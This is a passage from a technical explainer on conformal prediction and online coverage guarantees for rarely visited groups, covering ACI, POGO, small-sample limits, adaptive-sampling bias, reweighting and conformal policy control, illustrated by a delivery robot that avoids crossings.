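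Low regret alone does not guarantee coverage. In another of Ramalingam and colleagues' examples, the coverage target is 50%, half the rounds have a score of 0.5 and half a score of 1, and the context reveals which. A learner that uses a threshold of 0.4 when the score is 0.5 and 0.9 when it is 1 never covers the score. Yet its pinball loss, the standard loss for learning a threshold, is only 40% of the best single threshold's.

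### Normalised and decaying versions

*Normalization is Enough* (Lyu and Cheung, 2026) makes one change to group-conditional ACI: the threshold is the average of the active groups' numbers instead of their sum. This keeps the threshold on the same scale however many groups a context belongs to. According to Bharti and colleagues, who omit constant factors, the distance from the target is then at most the smaller of two quantities:

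√(Tk × ((1 − α)² + 2(1 − α)/η)) / n and 2^(k+1) × (1 + η) / (ηn).

The second quantity does not contain T. In the running example, with two groups, it equals 168/n and is the smaller of the two quantities after the first few hundred rounds. But it doubles with every additional group. Bharti and colleagues calculate that with 25 groups, it improves on the bound for plain group-conditional ACI only after about 4.5 × 10¹³ rounds.

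Another variant shrinks the step size over time, an idea Bharti and colleagues trace to *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025). A decaying step makes the threshold more stable, but the coverage guarantee tightens more slowly. If the step in round t is 0.05/t^0.1, Bharti and colleagues' formula gives a bound of roughly 4,250/n, more than twice the bound for a constant step.

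### POGO

All the versions of ACI require a step size, which nobody can tune reliably on data that may change arbitrarily. Bharti and colleagues' own method, POGO (Portfolios for Online Group Conformal), needs no step size. It also adds up one number per group to get the threshold, but derives each number from an imaginary investment account.

Each of the k accounts opens with a balance of 1/k and invests in two stocks whenever its group occurs. At 90% coverage, the first stock pays ten times the stake after a miss and nothing after a hit. The second pays 1.11 times the stake after a hit and nothing after a miss. For ordinary groups, the share of the balance that goes into the first stock is

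(misses so far + ½) / (visits so far + 1).

The group's number is its balance multiplied by (share − 0.1)/0.09. Too many misses push the share above 10% and widen the sets. When the group does not occur, neither its balance nor its number changes.

With two groups, the robot's threshold at its first crossing is 2.2, so the prediction set contains every possible outcome. If the sets keep covering the outcome, the next four thresholds are 0.46, 0.17, 0.06 and 0. POGO's sets therefore move between very large and very small during the first few visits to a group.

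In the proof, if a group's coverage stays away from the target in either direction, the investment rule makes that group's balance grow exponentially. But the sum of all the balances never exceeds 1 plus 0.9 times the sum of the scores so far, which grows at most linearly in T because each score is between 0 and 1. The exponent can therefore grow no faster than log T, which limits how far coverage can stray from the target.

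Their Theorem 4.1 turns this into an explicit bound. Let α be any tolerated miscoverage between 0 and 1, and suppose that the score in round t is at most D·t^q for some D > 0 and q ≥ 0. Define

U = ln(1 + (1 − α) × D(T + 1)^(q+1) / (q + 1)) + ½ ln(π(T + 1)) + ln k.

Then for every T ≥ 1 and every group with n > 0,

|coverage in the group − (1 − α)| ≤ (U + √(2nα(1 − α)U)) / n.

For partial memberships, n is the sum of the weights. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the data arise, and the scores may grow over time, whereas the ACI bounds need scores within a fixed range.

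In the running example α = 0.1, k = 2, D = 1 and q = 0, so U is 11.41 + 6.33 + 0.69 = 18.43. The bound is

18.4/n + √(3.32/n).

The bound is vacuous below 32 visits. Using the slightly sharper inequality that appears in the proof just before the final simplification would make the bound informative from 18 visits and lower its value at 100 visits from 0.37 to 0.25.

| Method | Bound for T = 100,000 | 100 visits | 1,000 visits | 8,163 visits | Bound shrinks to zero if n grows |
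|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, no overlap | 21/n | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.0026 | without limit |
| MVP, one of ten buckets | about 1/√n times a large constant | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | without limit |
| Group-conditional ACI | 1,940/n | vacuous | vacuous | 0.24 | faster than √T |
| Group-conditional ACI, decaying steps | 4,250/n | vacuous | vacuous | 0.52 | faster than T^0.55 |
| Group-conditional ACI, normalised | 168/n | vacuous | 0.17 | 0.021 | without limit |
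| POGO | 18.4/n + √(3.32/n) | 0.37 | 0.076 | 0.022 | faster than ln T |

The rows for the decaying and normalised versions may be off by a constant factor because Bharti and colleagues omit constants. The row for plain group-conditional ACI follows directly from the inequalities in Ramalingam and colleagues' proof.

For two groups that do not overlap, separate thresholds have by far the smallest bound. POGO's advantages are that it accepts overlapping groups and that its bound grows slowly with the number of groups. At 1,000 visits, the bound rises only from 0.076 with two groups to 0.084 with fifty.

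Part of POGO's bound at low counts comes from rounds without a crossing. If crossings overlap with no other group, the robot can run a separate copy of POGO on crossings alone, so that k = 1 and T = n. After ten crossings, U is then 4.2 instead of 18.4, and the bound is 0.69. This guarantees that the robot covered at least 21% of the ten outcomes, which is informative but of little practical use.

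Like the controller's certificate, all of these bounds describe realised averages and do not limit the chance of a miss at the next crossing.

### What "rare" meant in the experiments

Bharti and colleagues tested POGO on synthetic data with 50 overlapping groups over 50,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs. Two groups each occurred in 5% of rounds, and the other 48 each occurred in 25%. The two rarer groups' scores shifted over time, while the other groups' scores fluctuated only slightly. The coverage targets ranged from 90% to 99%.

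With scores between 0 and 1, every method except one configuration kept even the worst group within 3% of its target. POGO had the smallest sets on average, and its longest run of misses was within two of the best competitor's. A method with only a marginal guarantee had at most 70% coverage in the worst group. In another test, the scores of one rare group jumped by 0.6 a third of the way through. A version with decaying steps that had previously done well fell short of its target, while POGO still covered every group adequately.

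POGO did slightly worse on real data. Its coverage was 1 to 2% below target when predicting hospital patients' time in intensive care and daily stock prices, and its prediction sets were slightly smaller than those of the alternatives.

In the synthetic test, a "rare" group had about 2,500 visits, enough for POGO's theorem to guarantee coverage within 4.7 percentage points of a 90% target. The experiment therefore supports the method for groups that are uncommon but visited regularly. It provides little evidence about groups with ten or a hundred visits, where the bounds are wide or vacuous.

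### Groups that become ever rarer

Bharti and colleagues also consider the case where a group's share of the rounds falls towards zero. The bound for group-conditional ACI has √T in the numerator, so it shrinks to zero only if n grows faster than √T. POGO's bound does so only if n grows faster than ln T. The next table applies these bounds to the four designs from the previous section. Each cell gives the bound after 100,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, in that order, and a bound of 0.9 or more is vacuous.

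| Growth of the visit count | Visits | Separate thresholds | Group-conditional ACI | POGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to T | 8,163, then 81,633 | 0.0026, then 0.0003 | 0.24, then 0.075 | 0.022, then 0.007 |
| As √T | 316, then 1,000 | 0.066, then 0.021 | 6.1, then 6.1 | 0.16, then 0.085 |
| As log T | 17, then 20 | 1.2, then 1.05 | 114, then 307 | 1.5, then 1.5 |
| Not at all | 10, then 10 | 2.1, then 2.1 | 194, then 613 | 2.4, then 2.8 |

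When a robot enters crossings at a rate of 1/√T, which is the boundary case for group-conditional ACI, that method's bound stays at 6.1 however long the robot runs. POGO's bound keeps falling for the same robot.

The robot that retries a crossing each time the number of rounds doubles is on POGO's boundary. Its bound approaches 1.47 and never becomes informative. With a separate threshold, the bound would first become informative at the 24th crossing, in round 8,388,608.

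After the robot gives up on crossings at its tenth visit, its record there no longer changes, but two of the bounds keep getting worse because their formulas depend on T. POGO's theorem holds at every T, so we can apply it at the last visit and keep that bound. If the tenth visit came in round 100, the bound would be 1.2, which is still vacuous.

Bharti and colleagues call a group with vanishing frequency a "rare scenario". That is reasonable for hospital patients or trading days, because the prediction method does not affect how often each group appears. But such groups may be normal for a robot that takes detours after failures.

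All of these bounds hold even when an adversary who reacts to the learner chooses the contexts, so avoidance does not invalidate them. It does reduce n, the number of visits to the avoided group. Bharti and colleagues assume that n > 0 for every group. Their stated goal is coverage that converges to the target in every group, which generally requires n to keep growing. If a robot stops entering crossings after ten, its coverage there stays at whatever it was after the tenth. A robot that has never entered a crossing has undefined coverage there, because the ratio is zero divided by zero.

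## What a few visits can certify about the next one

Suppose for now that crossings are independent draws from one distribution, that the robot uses the same settings at all of them, and that the engineers chose the number of crossings n before the first one. (If the results influence when the robot stops crossing, the formulas below can fail.) Under these assumptions, the robot has the same unknown probability p of failing at every crossing, including the next one, and p is also its long-run failure rate.

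### Visits without a failure

If the robot fails at a share p of crossings, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is therefore evidence against high values of p. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Crossings entered without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
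|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | undefined |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 59 | 0.0495 | 0.0508 |
| 299 | 0.00997 | 0.01003 |

Even if the avoiding robot made all ten of its crossings safely, it might still fail on one crossing in four. Supporting the 5% target takes 59 crossings without a failure, and a 1% failure rate takes 299. Assuming independence does help when there are few crossings. This limit is slightly informative after one crossing, at 0.95, whereas the separate controller's bound for arbitrary sequences was vacuous until the 23rd.

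"95% confidence" means that if many teams tested their robots this way, at most 5% of them would report a limit below their robot's true failure rate. It does not mean that this robot's true failure rate has a 95% chance of being below its reported limit.

The last column of the table is the "rule of three", 3/n. It approximates the exact limit when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. They call it Hanley's formula, after a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At 30 cases it gives 0.100 and the exact limit is 0.095, but for smaller samples it is noticeably too high. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments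 and Replies*, proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact limit from three cases upwards. For ten crossings it gives 0.256, and the exact limit is 0.259.

An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% limits to be conservative can backfire when they feed into later predictions or decisions. If the delivery robot's planner treated 0.26, the upper limit after ten crossings without a failure, as the failure rate, it would take detours. The robot would then record no more crossings, so the limit would stay at 0.26.

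The same article recommends a Bayesian analysis that starts from real prior information, since priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting decisions. After ten crossings without a failure, the chance of failure at the next one is 1/12, or 8.3%, under a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, and 4.5% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. A 5% target would therefore rule out the robot under the first prior but not the second.

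Combining limits also makes them too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the robot completes ten routes, each with one crossing and one loading bay, without a failure. The limit on its failure rate per route is 0.26. But combining separate limits of 0.26 for crossings and 0.26 for loading bays gives 1 − 0.74² = 0.45 for the same route.

### When some visits failed

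If the robot failed k times in n crossings, the upper limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. After ten crossings, it is 0.39 with one failure, 0.51 with two, 0.78 with five and 1 with ten.

Every failure also raises the number of visits needed to support the 5% target, from 59 with no failures to 93 with one and 124 with two. A good robot can easily fail the shortest test. With a true failure rate of 1%, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 crossings without a failure. It has a 76% chance of at most one failure in 93 crossings and an 87% chance of at most two in 124. The engineers must choose one of these tests beforehand, because starting with the shortest and extending it whenever the robot fails would give a bad robot several chances to pass.

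Ten visits are too few to show that a robot fails at no more than 5% of crossings, but they can provide strong evidence that it fails more often. A robot with a 5% failure rate has only about a 1% chance of failing three or more times in ten crossings. In the visiting run, the robot failed at 4,082 of 8,163 crossings, which puts its true failure rate between about 49% and 51%, roughly ten times the 5% target.

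### Calibrating prediction sets within a group

The same limits apply to prediction sets if the engineers fixed the threshold before the test, with a miss in place of a failure. They could instead use the crossings to choose the threshold, as the earlier method does separately for each group. That method is usually called Mondrian conformal prediction, but Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) call it "group-balanced" conformal prediction in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*.

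With n past crossings and a tolerated miscoverage α, the threshold is the m-th smallest of the past scores, where m is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The next crossing's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

If m is greater than n, there is no such score. The method then returns every possible outcome, as it does for a group with no past scores. To avoid this, (n + 1)(1 − α) must be at most n, which gives

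n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A threshold based on past scores needs at least nine visits to guarantee 90% coverage. With only eight, the next score has a one-in-nine chance of being the largest so far, so even a threshold at the largest past score would miss 11% of the time. Without further assumptions, only a set containing every outcome would then guarantee 90% coverage.

Splitting a group makes this worse, because "crossings after dark" and "crossings after dark in rain" each need their own nine visits. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) recounts an impossibility result for the extreme case, where every context is its own group. If contexts vary continuously and a method guarantees 90% coverage in every context for any distribution, then in almost every context its prediction set is infinitely large at least 90% of the time. Guarantees for groups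 named in advance avoid this result, but only if each group receives enough visits.

### How much coverage varies between samples

The 90% coverage from nine crossings is an average over all the samples of nine that the robot might have drawn. The robot has only one such sample, so its sets may cover fewer than 90% of future pedestrians. If its nine crossings happened to be easy, its threshold is too low and stays too low for every later crossing.

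Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues study this problem in engineering models, such as models of the pressure on an aircraft's surface, where some regions have few data points. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the coverage of a threshold at the m-th smallest of n scores follows a Beta(m, n − m + 1) distribution. This formula does not depend on the model or on how its errors are distributed, so a better pedestrian model would make the robot's sets smaller without making their coverage more predictable.

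With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues report that about 46% of the resulting predictors have coverage below 90% and about 10% have coverage below 86%. For the robot, the formula gives:

| Past crossings | Average coverage | One sample in twenty gives coverage below |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | 72% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 74% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 77% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 85% |
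| 1,000 | 90.0% | 88% |
| 8,163 | 90.0% | 89.5% |

The 74% for ten crossings matches the earlier limit of 0.26 on the failure rate because the calculation is the same. The threshold is the largest of the ten past scores, so none of the ten can be a miss, as in the case of ten crossings without a failure.

Duchi gives a simpler approximation, which he credits to Vladimir Vovk. If the threshold is the ordinary 90th percentile of the n past scores, without the small correction for sample size, then with 95% confidence its coverage is at least 90% minus √(1.5/n). The subtracted amount is 39 percentage points for ten crossings, 12 for 100 and 1.4 for 8,163. Duchi's second bound uses the fact that coverage varies less when the target is close to 100%. At a 90% target, it is tighter than the first only after about a hundred visits, and for ten crossings it guarantees only 4% coverage.

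In the method Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose, the user sets a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the threshold is the smallest score that reaches that minimum with that confidence. With 100 crossings, a 90% minimum and 95% confidence, the threshold is the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. Average coverage rises to about 95%, and the prediction sets get larger.

They describe the new guarantee as useful for a dataset of any size, but it also requires a minimum amount of data. Even with the largest of n scores as the threshold, coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ, and it takes at least 29 crossings to bring that probability below 5%.

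| Coverage wanted | Visits for a finite set, with coverage right on average | Visits for a finite set, with 95% confidence in its coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

With fewer visits, the user has to accept a lower minimum coverage or less confidence, as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest for cases where the sets become too large. After ten crossings, the robot could claim coverage of at least 74% with 95% confidence, or at least 90% with 65% confidence.

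### Bounds that depend on a group's share

Mondrian prediction handles each group on its own, which is awkward when groups overlap. Duchi analyses a method that fits all the groups together. It adds up one number for each group that contains the context, as group-conditional ACI does, but it fits those numbers in one go on a fixed calibration sample. Let T be the number of calibration rounds across all groups and d the number of groups. For groups that do not overlap, his first result is that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−Tt²), every group's coverage is at least

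1 − α − (4 / share of the group) × (√((d/T) ln(T/d)) + t),

where the share is the probability that a round falls in that group. (Here the rounds of all groups together are independent draws from a fixed mix, so the visit count itself is random.)

Dividing by the share makes the bound very weak for rare groups. With 100,000 rounds, two groups and 95% confidence, the possible shortfall is 0.081 divided by the share. A group that makes up half of all rounds could fall 16 percentage points short of its target. For crossings, at 8.2% of rounds, the possible shortfall is 0.99, so the bound guarantees nothing. Calibrating separately on the same 8,163 crossings would guarantee 89.5% coverage with the same confidence. For the avoiding robot's share of 0.01%, the formula gives a shortfall of over 800.

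A sharper result in the same paper, which also allows overlapping groups, replaces the share with the expected visit count, T × share. Apart from logarithms, the shortfall is then at most a constant times

√(α / expected visits) + 1 / expected visits.

Duchi does not give the constant. If it were 1, the full formula, including the logarithms, would give a shortfall of about 0.02 for the visiting robot and 3.5 for the avoiding one. A group can therefore make up a tiny fraction of the rounds and still have a useful guarantee, if the run is long enough to include many visits to it.

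Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues (2025), in *FedCF*, give a minimum count for a different kind of guarantee, which limits how far coverage may differ between groups for a given favourable outcome. They work on federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, build a shared model without handing over their raw data. With K clients and a largest permitted difference of c, the prediction sets can be non-vacuous only if every group-outcome pair has at least 2K/c calibration cases.

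If the permitted difference is 10 percentage points, a single delivery robot needs 20 crossings for each outcome of interest, and a fleet of 50 needs 1,000. The requirement grows with the number of robots because each robot's count adds its own uncertainty to the total. But the 1,000 crossings can come from anywhere in the fleet, so some robots may have none.

### A city full of crossings

Suppose the company now sends the avoiding robot, with its settings unchanged, to a city where half of all stretches are crowded crossings and no route avoids them. Its overall failure rate is then the average of its rates on clear pavement and at crossings. The rate on clear pavement is about 5%, but the rate at crossings could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%.

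The robot's ten past crossings narrow this range. If it failed at none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate at crossings is 0.26, and its overall failure rate is at most about 15%. If it failed at five, the upper limit is 0.78, and the overall rate could be as high as 41%. The certificate of 0.05021 does not help, because it covered rounds that were almost all on clear pavement. Keeping the controller running in the new city may not provide another certificate, because without detours there may be no safe value.

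The same change of mix affects prediction sets. Suppose pedestrians at crossings are so much harder to predict that every crossing score is higher than every pavement score. A threshold at the 90th percentile of the robot's old rounds is a pavement score, so the prediction sets miss at every crossing. Coverage was still 90% in the old city, but it falls to 45% in the new one.

*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) corrects for this by reweighting the old scores to match the new mix. If a group makes up a share q of the new rounds and has n past scores, each gets weight q/n. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the weighted scores. The method assumes that only the mix has changed, so crossings in the new city come from the same distribution as those in the old one.

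Their theorem puts average coverage in the new mix at

1 − α − (the largest q/n among groups with at least one visit)

or higher. The reason is that swapping one past crossing for a new one shifts the weighted distribution by at most q/n. The guarantee therefore depends on the worst-sampled group, however many visits the others have. In the new city, where q = 0.5 for crossings, it works out as follows:

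| Past crossings | Weight of each crossing score | Guaranteed coverage in the new city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100%, with infinite sets |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 85% |
| 8,163 | 0.00006 | 89.99% |

The first crossing lowers the guarantee, because the method stops returning infinite sets and relies on a single score instead.

The 85% for ten crossings is an average over both pavement and crossings, and over the possible samples of ten crossings. If every crossing score is higher than every pavement score, the reweighted threshold is the eighth smallest of the ten crossing scores. The robot then covers everything on clear pavement and an average of 73% at crossings, or 86% overall. But in one sample out of twenty, coverage is below 49% at crossings and below 75% overall.

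Bhattacharyya and Barber show that their bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. In their worst case, with five equally common groups and a single past score in the smallest, a target of 80% yields coverage of 70%. They built this case to be as difficult as possible, placing the smallest group's scores exactly where the threshold falls, and they note that in typical problems the average group size may matter more than the smallest.

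That reassurance is weaker for a robot that avoids hard contexts, because its smallest group also has the highest scores. Once that group makes up more than a tenth of the new rounds, the 90% threshold is likely to fall among those scores. In the example with ten crossings, the loss is 3.6 percentage points out of a possible 5.

A corrected version of the method restores the full 90% by using a higher threshold for groups with few visits. For crossings, it takes the ninth smallest of the ten scores instead of the eighth, which raises average coverage there to 82% and overall coverage to 91%. If there are fewer than five past crossings, it returns every outcome at crossings.

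If the robot has never entered a crossing, no correction helps. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that if unvisited groups make up more than a share α of the new rounds, any method that guarantees 1 − α coverage for every distribution must produce sets of infinite average size. The old data would be the same wherever pedestrians at crossings go, so the method must include every position often enough to cover the case in which they all go there. If unvisited groups make up less than that share, the method can meet its target even if its sets are wrong every time in those groups. If crossings make up 8% of the new rounds, the robot could reach 90% coverage without covering a single pedestrian at a crossing.

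The company also needs to know the new mix, which is comparatively easy to learn because it requires no outcomes. If the company estimates the mix from m randomly chosen stretches of the new city, the guarantee falls by about 1/(m + 1), or one percentage point for 99 stretches.

It is much harder to check that crossings in the new city resemble the ten the robot has already entered. Because the robot avoids crossings, those ten were probably the quietest it reached, but in the new city it has to enter every crossing it reaches.

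## When the controller chooses which hard rounds it sees

The bounds for arbitrary sequences still hold when the robot chooses which crossings to enter, but they cover only the crossings it entered. Suppose a robot with a separate dial for crossings reached 20,000 of them and detoured around 19,000. The bound on its failure rate, 0.05 + 21/n, is then 0.071 for the 1,000 crossings it entered, but it does not limit how often the robot would have failed at the other 19,000.

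The tighter limits for independent draws assumed that the engineers fixed n in advance and that every crossing came from the same distribution. A robot that reacts to its own failures can break both assumptions.

### Averages over a random number of visits

Suppose a robot fails at half of all crossings. It tries one crossing, tries a second only if the first succeeded, and then stops.

| What happens | Probability | Recorded failure rate |
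|---|---|---|
| Failure at the first crossing | 1/2 | 100% |
| One clean crossing, then a failure | 1/4 | 50% |
| Two clean crossings | 1/4 | 0% |

The recorded failure rate averages 62.5%, although the risk was 50% at every crossing. The average is higher because the controller stops after an early failure, so no later success can lower the rate, but crosses again after a success and may then fail.

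The distortion grows if the robot keeps crossing until its first failure and then gives up. Its recorded failure rate is then 1/n. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, work out the average for a rule of this kind. For a true failure rate p, it is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

which gives 69% for a robot that fails at half of its crossings and 16% for one that fails at 5%.

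Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general version of this result. If better results from an option make a learner more likely to choose it again, the option's average result at a fixed round is, in expectation, below its true mean. This is the mechanism of the hot stove effect. With more than two options, the proof also requires that when the learner passes over an option, that option's earlier results do not affect which of the others the learner chooses.

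In one of their examples, a learner tries two options once each and then repeats whichever did better. If each option has a 50% chance of success, its recorded success rate averages 43.75%. In their simulations, the bias in the best option's estimated average soon vanished under a method that favours little-tried options, but persisted under one that always chose the option with the highest average so far.

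Shin and colleagues give an exact formula for the bias of an average over n visits:

bias = −(covariance of the average and n) / (expected n).

In the two-crossing example, the covariance is −0.1875 and the expected number of crossings is 1.5, so the bias is 0.125, which matches the table. The proof uses the fact that expected failures equal p times expected crossings. A company with 1,000 such robots can therefore expect about 750 failures in 1,500 crossings, which is the correct 50%. The company should add up the robots' counts instead of averaging their individual rates.

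The bias so far has made crossings look more dangerous than they are, which is the safer error for a certificate. But the bias can also make them look safer. If engineers test the robot until its first clean crossing and then stop, its recorded failure rate averages 31% even though the true rate is 50%. Reporting only the best-performing of several groups also makes the record look too good.

For this reason, Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners. The two theorems are compatible, since the earlier one concerns an option and a round fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues also prove that for lil'UCB, a method that uses the data to determine when to stop and which option to report as best, the reported average is always too high in expectation.

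### Limits that hold at every visit count

A random visit count also undermines confidence limits. If the engineers start with the 59-crossing test of the 5% target and extend it to 93 crossings after one failure and 124 after a second, a robot with a true failure rate of 5% passes with probability 9.3%, not 5%. If they kept extending the test this way indefinitely, the robot would be certain to pass eventually.

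A confidence sequence avoids this problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid uniformly over an unbounded time horizon. A 95% interval for a fixed n has at least a 95% chance of being right at that n, whereas with a 95% confidence sequence there is at least a 95% chance that every interval is right. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the engineers can therefore stop at any time and for any reason, including the results so far.

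Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use a simple construction. They divide the permitted error probability δ among all possible visit counts, giving the share 6δ/(π²n²) to count n. These shares add up to δ. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, at each count gives

true failure rate ≤ recorded failure rate + √( ln(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n) )

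for every n at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of how many failures occurred, so it is wasteful when there were few. Dividing δ in the same way also works with the exact limit for a record without failures. With δ = 0.05:

| Crossings | Hoeffding margin, n fixed | Hoeffding margin, every n | Exact limit with no failures, n fixed | Exact limit with no failures, every n |
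|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.093 | 0.0030 | 0.017 |

Letting the engineers stop at any time makes the Hoeffding margin 1.6 times as wide at ten crossings and 2.4 times as wide at 1,000. Under the exact limit, meeting the 5% target now takes 290 crossings without a failure instead of 59. Much of this increase comes from allowing for infinitely many checks. If the engineers plan only three checks and give each a third of the 5% error probability, 80 crossings without a failure are enough. Howard and colleagues also construct sequences that narrow faster for large n.

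A confidence sequence does not correct the bias in the recorded average. If the robot stops crossing, the interval stays as wide as it was at the last crossing. The sequence is also valid only if each new crossing carries the same risk, whatever happened before.

### When the robot enters only quiet crossings

Suppose the robot reaches one in five crossings during a quiet moment and the rest when they are busy. It fails at 10% of quiet crossings and 60% of busy ones, so its failure rate if it entered all of them would be

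0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.50,

as in the visiting run. If it enters only the quiet ones, it will fail about 100 times in 1,000 crossings, and the confidence sequence will put its failure rate at no more than 0.19. This limit is correct for the crossings it chooses to enter. But its failure rate at all the crossings it reaches would be 0.50, and further visits would only bring the limit closer to 0.10.

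Dividing crossings into a quiet and a busy group would reveal the problem, because the busy group would have zero visits. A larger sample or a stricter confidence level would not reveal it. To make this division, someone has to think of the distinction in advance, and the robot has to record how busy each crossing was.

### Reweighting and its conditions

If the robot enters some busy crossings, its engineers can correct for the selection. Suppose it enters every quiet crossing and a random 5% of busy ones. Of 1,000 crossings it reaches, it enters about 200 quiet ones, with 20 failures, and 40 busy ones, with 24 failures. The recorded failure rate is 44/240, or 18%.

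To estimate the rate for a robot that enters every crossing, each visit receives the weight

new probability of entering ÷ old probability of entering.

A quiet crossing has weight 1/1 = 1 and a busy one has weight 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted failure rate is

(20 × 1 + 24 × 20) / (200 × 1 + 40 × 20) = 500/1,000 = 0.50,

which is correct. But one failure more or less at a busy crossing now moves the estimate by two percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 240 weighted visits are worth about 62 unweighted ones.

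The correction fails if the robot never enters a busy crossing, just as reweighting could not help with an unvisited group in the new city. Computing the weight would mean dividing by zero, and the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. The old behaviour must therefore have had a positive probability of visiting every context that matters under the new one. A planner that enters only when it counts fewer than five pedestrians violates this condition, however long it runs. The usual remedy is an exploration floor.

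A very small probability satisfies the condition but may not help in practice. If the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering each busy crossing and reaches 800 of them, there is a 45% chance that it enters none. The weighted estimate is then about 10%, and nothing in the data shows that it is wrong.

The simple ratio also assumes that the old probabilities did not depend on earlier results. In ordinary covariate shift, the mix of contexts and actions changes between the old data and the new, but each combination still has the same distribution of outcomes. Under feedback covariate shift, the new mix also depends on earlier outcomes. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Fannjiang and others with the first formal treatment of feedback covariate shift (*Conformal Policy Control*, 2026).

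If a robot that gives up after its first failure has one clean crossing and one failure on record, the failure must have come second. With a fixed number of independent crossings, either order would be equally likely. An exact correction therefore weights every possible order of the data by its probability under the rules in force at the time. Ten past rounds and one new one already have about 40 million possible orders, so practical methods rely on approximations.

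### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues use such weights to decide how boldly a system may act. They start with a safe policy, a rule for choosing actions that is already known to keep average loss within a tolerance, and a bolder policy that promises better performance. Their method has three steps:

1. For each action, it caps the ratio of the bold policy's probability to the safe policy's, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
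2. Starting from the lowest cap, it reweights the past losses to estimate the average loss of the resulting policy. As a precaution, it counts the coming round as the worst possible loss.
3. It raises the cap until this estimate would exceed the tolerance.

Suppose the delivery robot's safe policy enters 5% of the crossings it reaches and fails at half of those, while its bold policy would enter 90%. A detour counts as zero loss, and the tolerance is 5 failures per 100 crossings reached. If the engineers knew the failure rate exactly, they could let the robot enter 10%. Calibrating on data from the safe policy gives:

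| Crossings reached | Crossings entered | Failures | Highest share the robot may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 5.1% |
| 200 | 10 | 5 | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 9.6% |

With few visits, the robot must stay close to its old behaviour. More data let it come closer to 10%.

Their theorem puts the expected loss at no more than

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the cap changes, in relative terms, if one data point is replaced. In the example with ten entered crossings, replacing one failure with a detour raises the cap by about 22%. If ε were 0.22, the guarantee would be 26% instead of 5%. A few visits to hard contexts can thus leave the guarantee weak even after the method has chosen a cautious policy.

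The theorem also requires every action that is possible under one policy to be possible under the others. For a robot, the obvious safe policy is to detour around every crossing, but this produces no data about entering one. The capped policy would never enter a crossing either, because its probability of entering is capped at a multiple of the safe policy's probability, which is zero. Prinster and colleagues suggest meeting the requirement by mixing a little of the safe policy into the bold one. That does not help here because the safe policy is the one missing an action, so it must itself enter some crossings.

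Prinster and colleagues tested this kind of control in two settings. In the first, a model chose its own training examples under artificial constraints, using three datasets on robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. The method kept the violation rate at the 20% tolerance while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases below that of an unconstrained model.

In the second, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial version of a molecular design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraint. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the search by reducing the number of trials wasted on unusable sequences. This result does not show that strict safety limits also improve performance, because a wasted trial does little harm in this problem, whereas a robot could not operate with a 60% failure rate.

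As Prinster and colleagues point out, the guarantee is an average over contexts and possible datasets. In the example, the robot fails at half of the crossings it enters, but it still meets its tolerance because it avoids more than 90% of all crossings.

### Guarantees for the policy actually chosen

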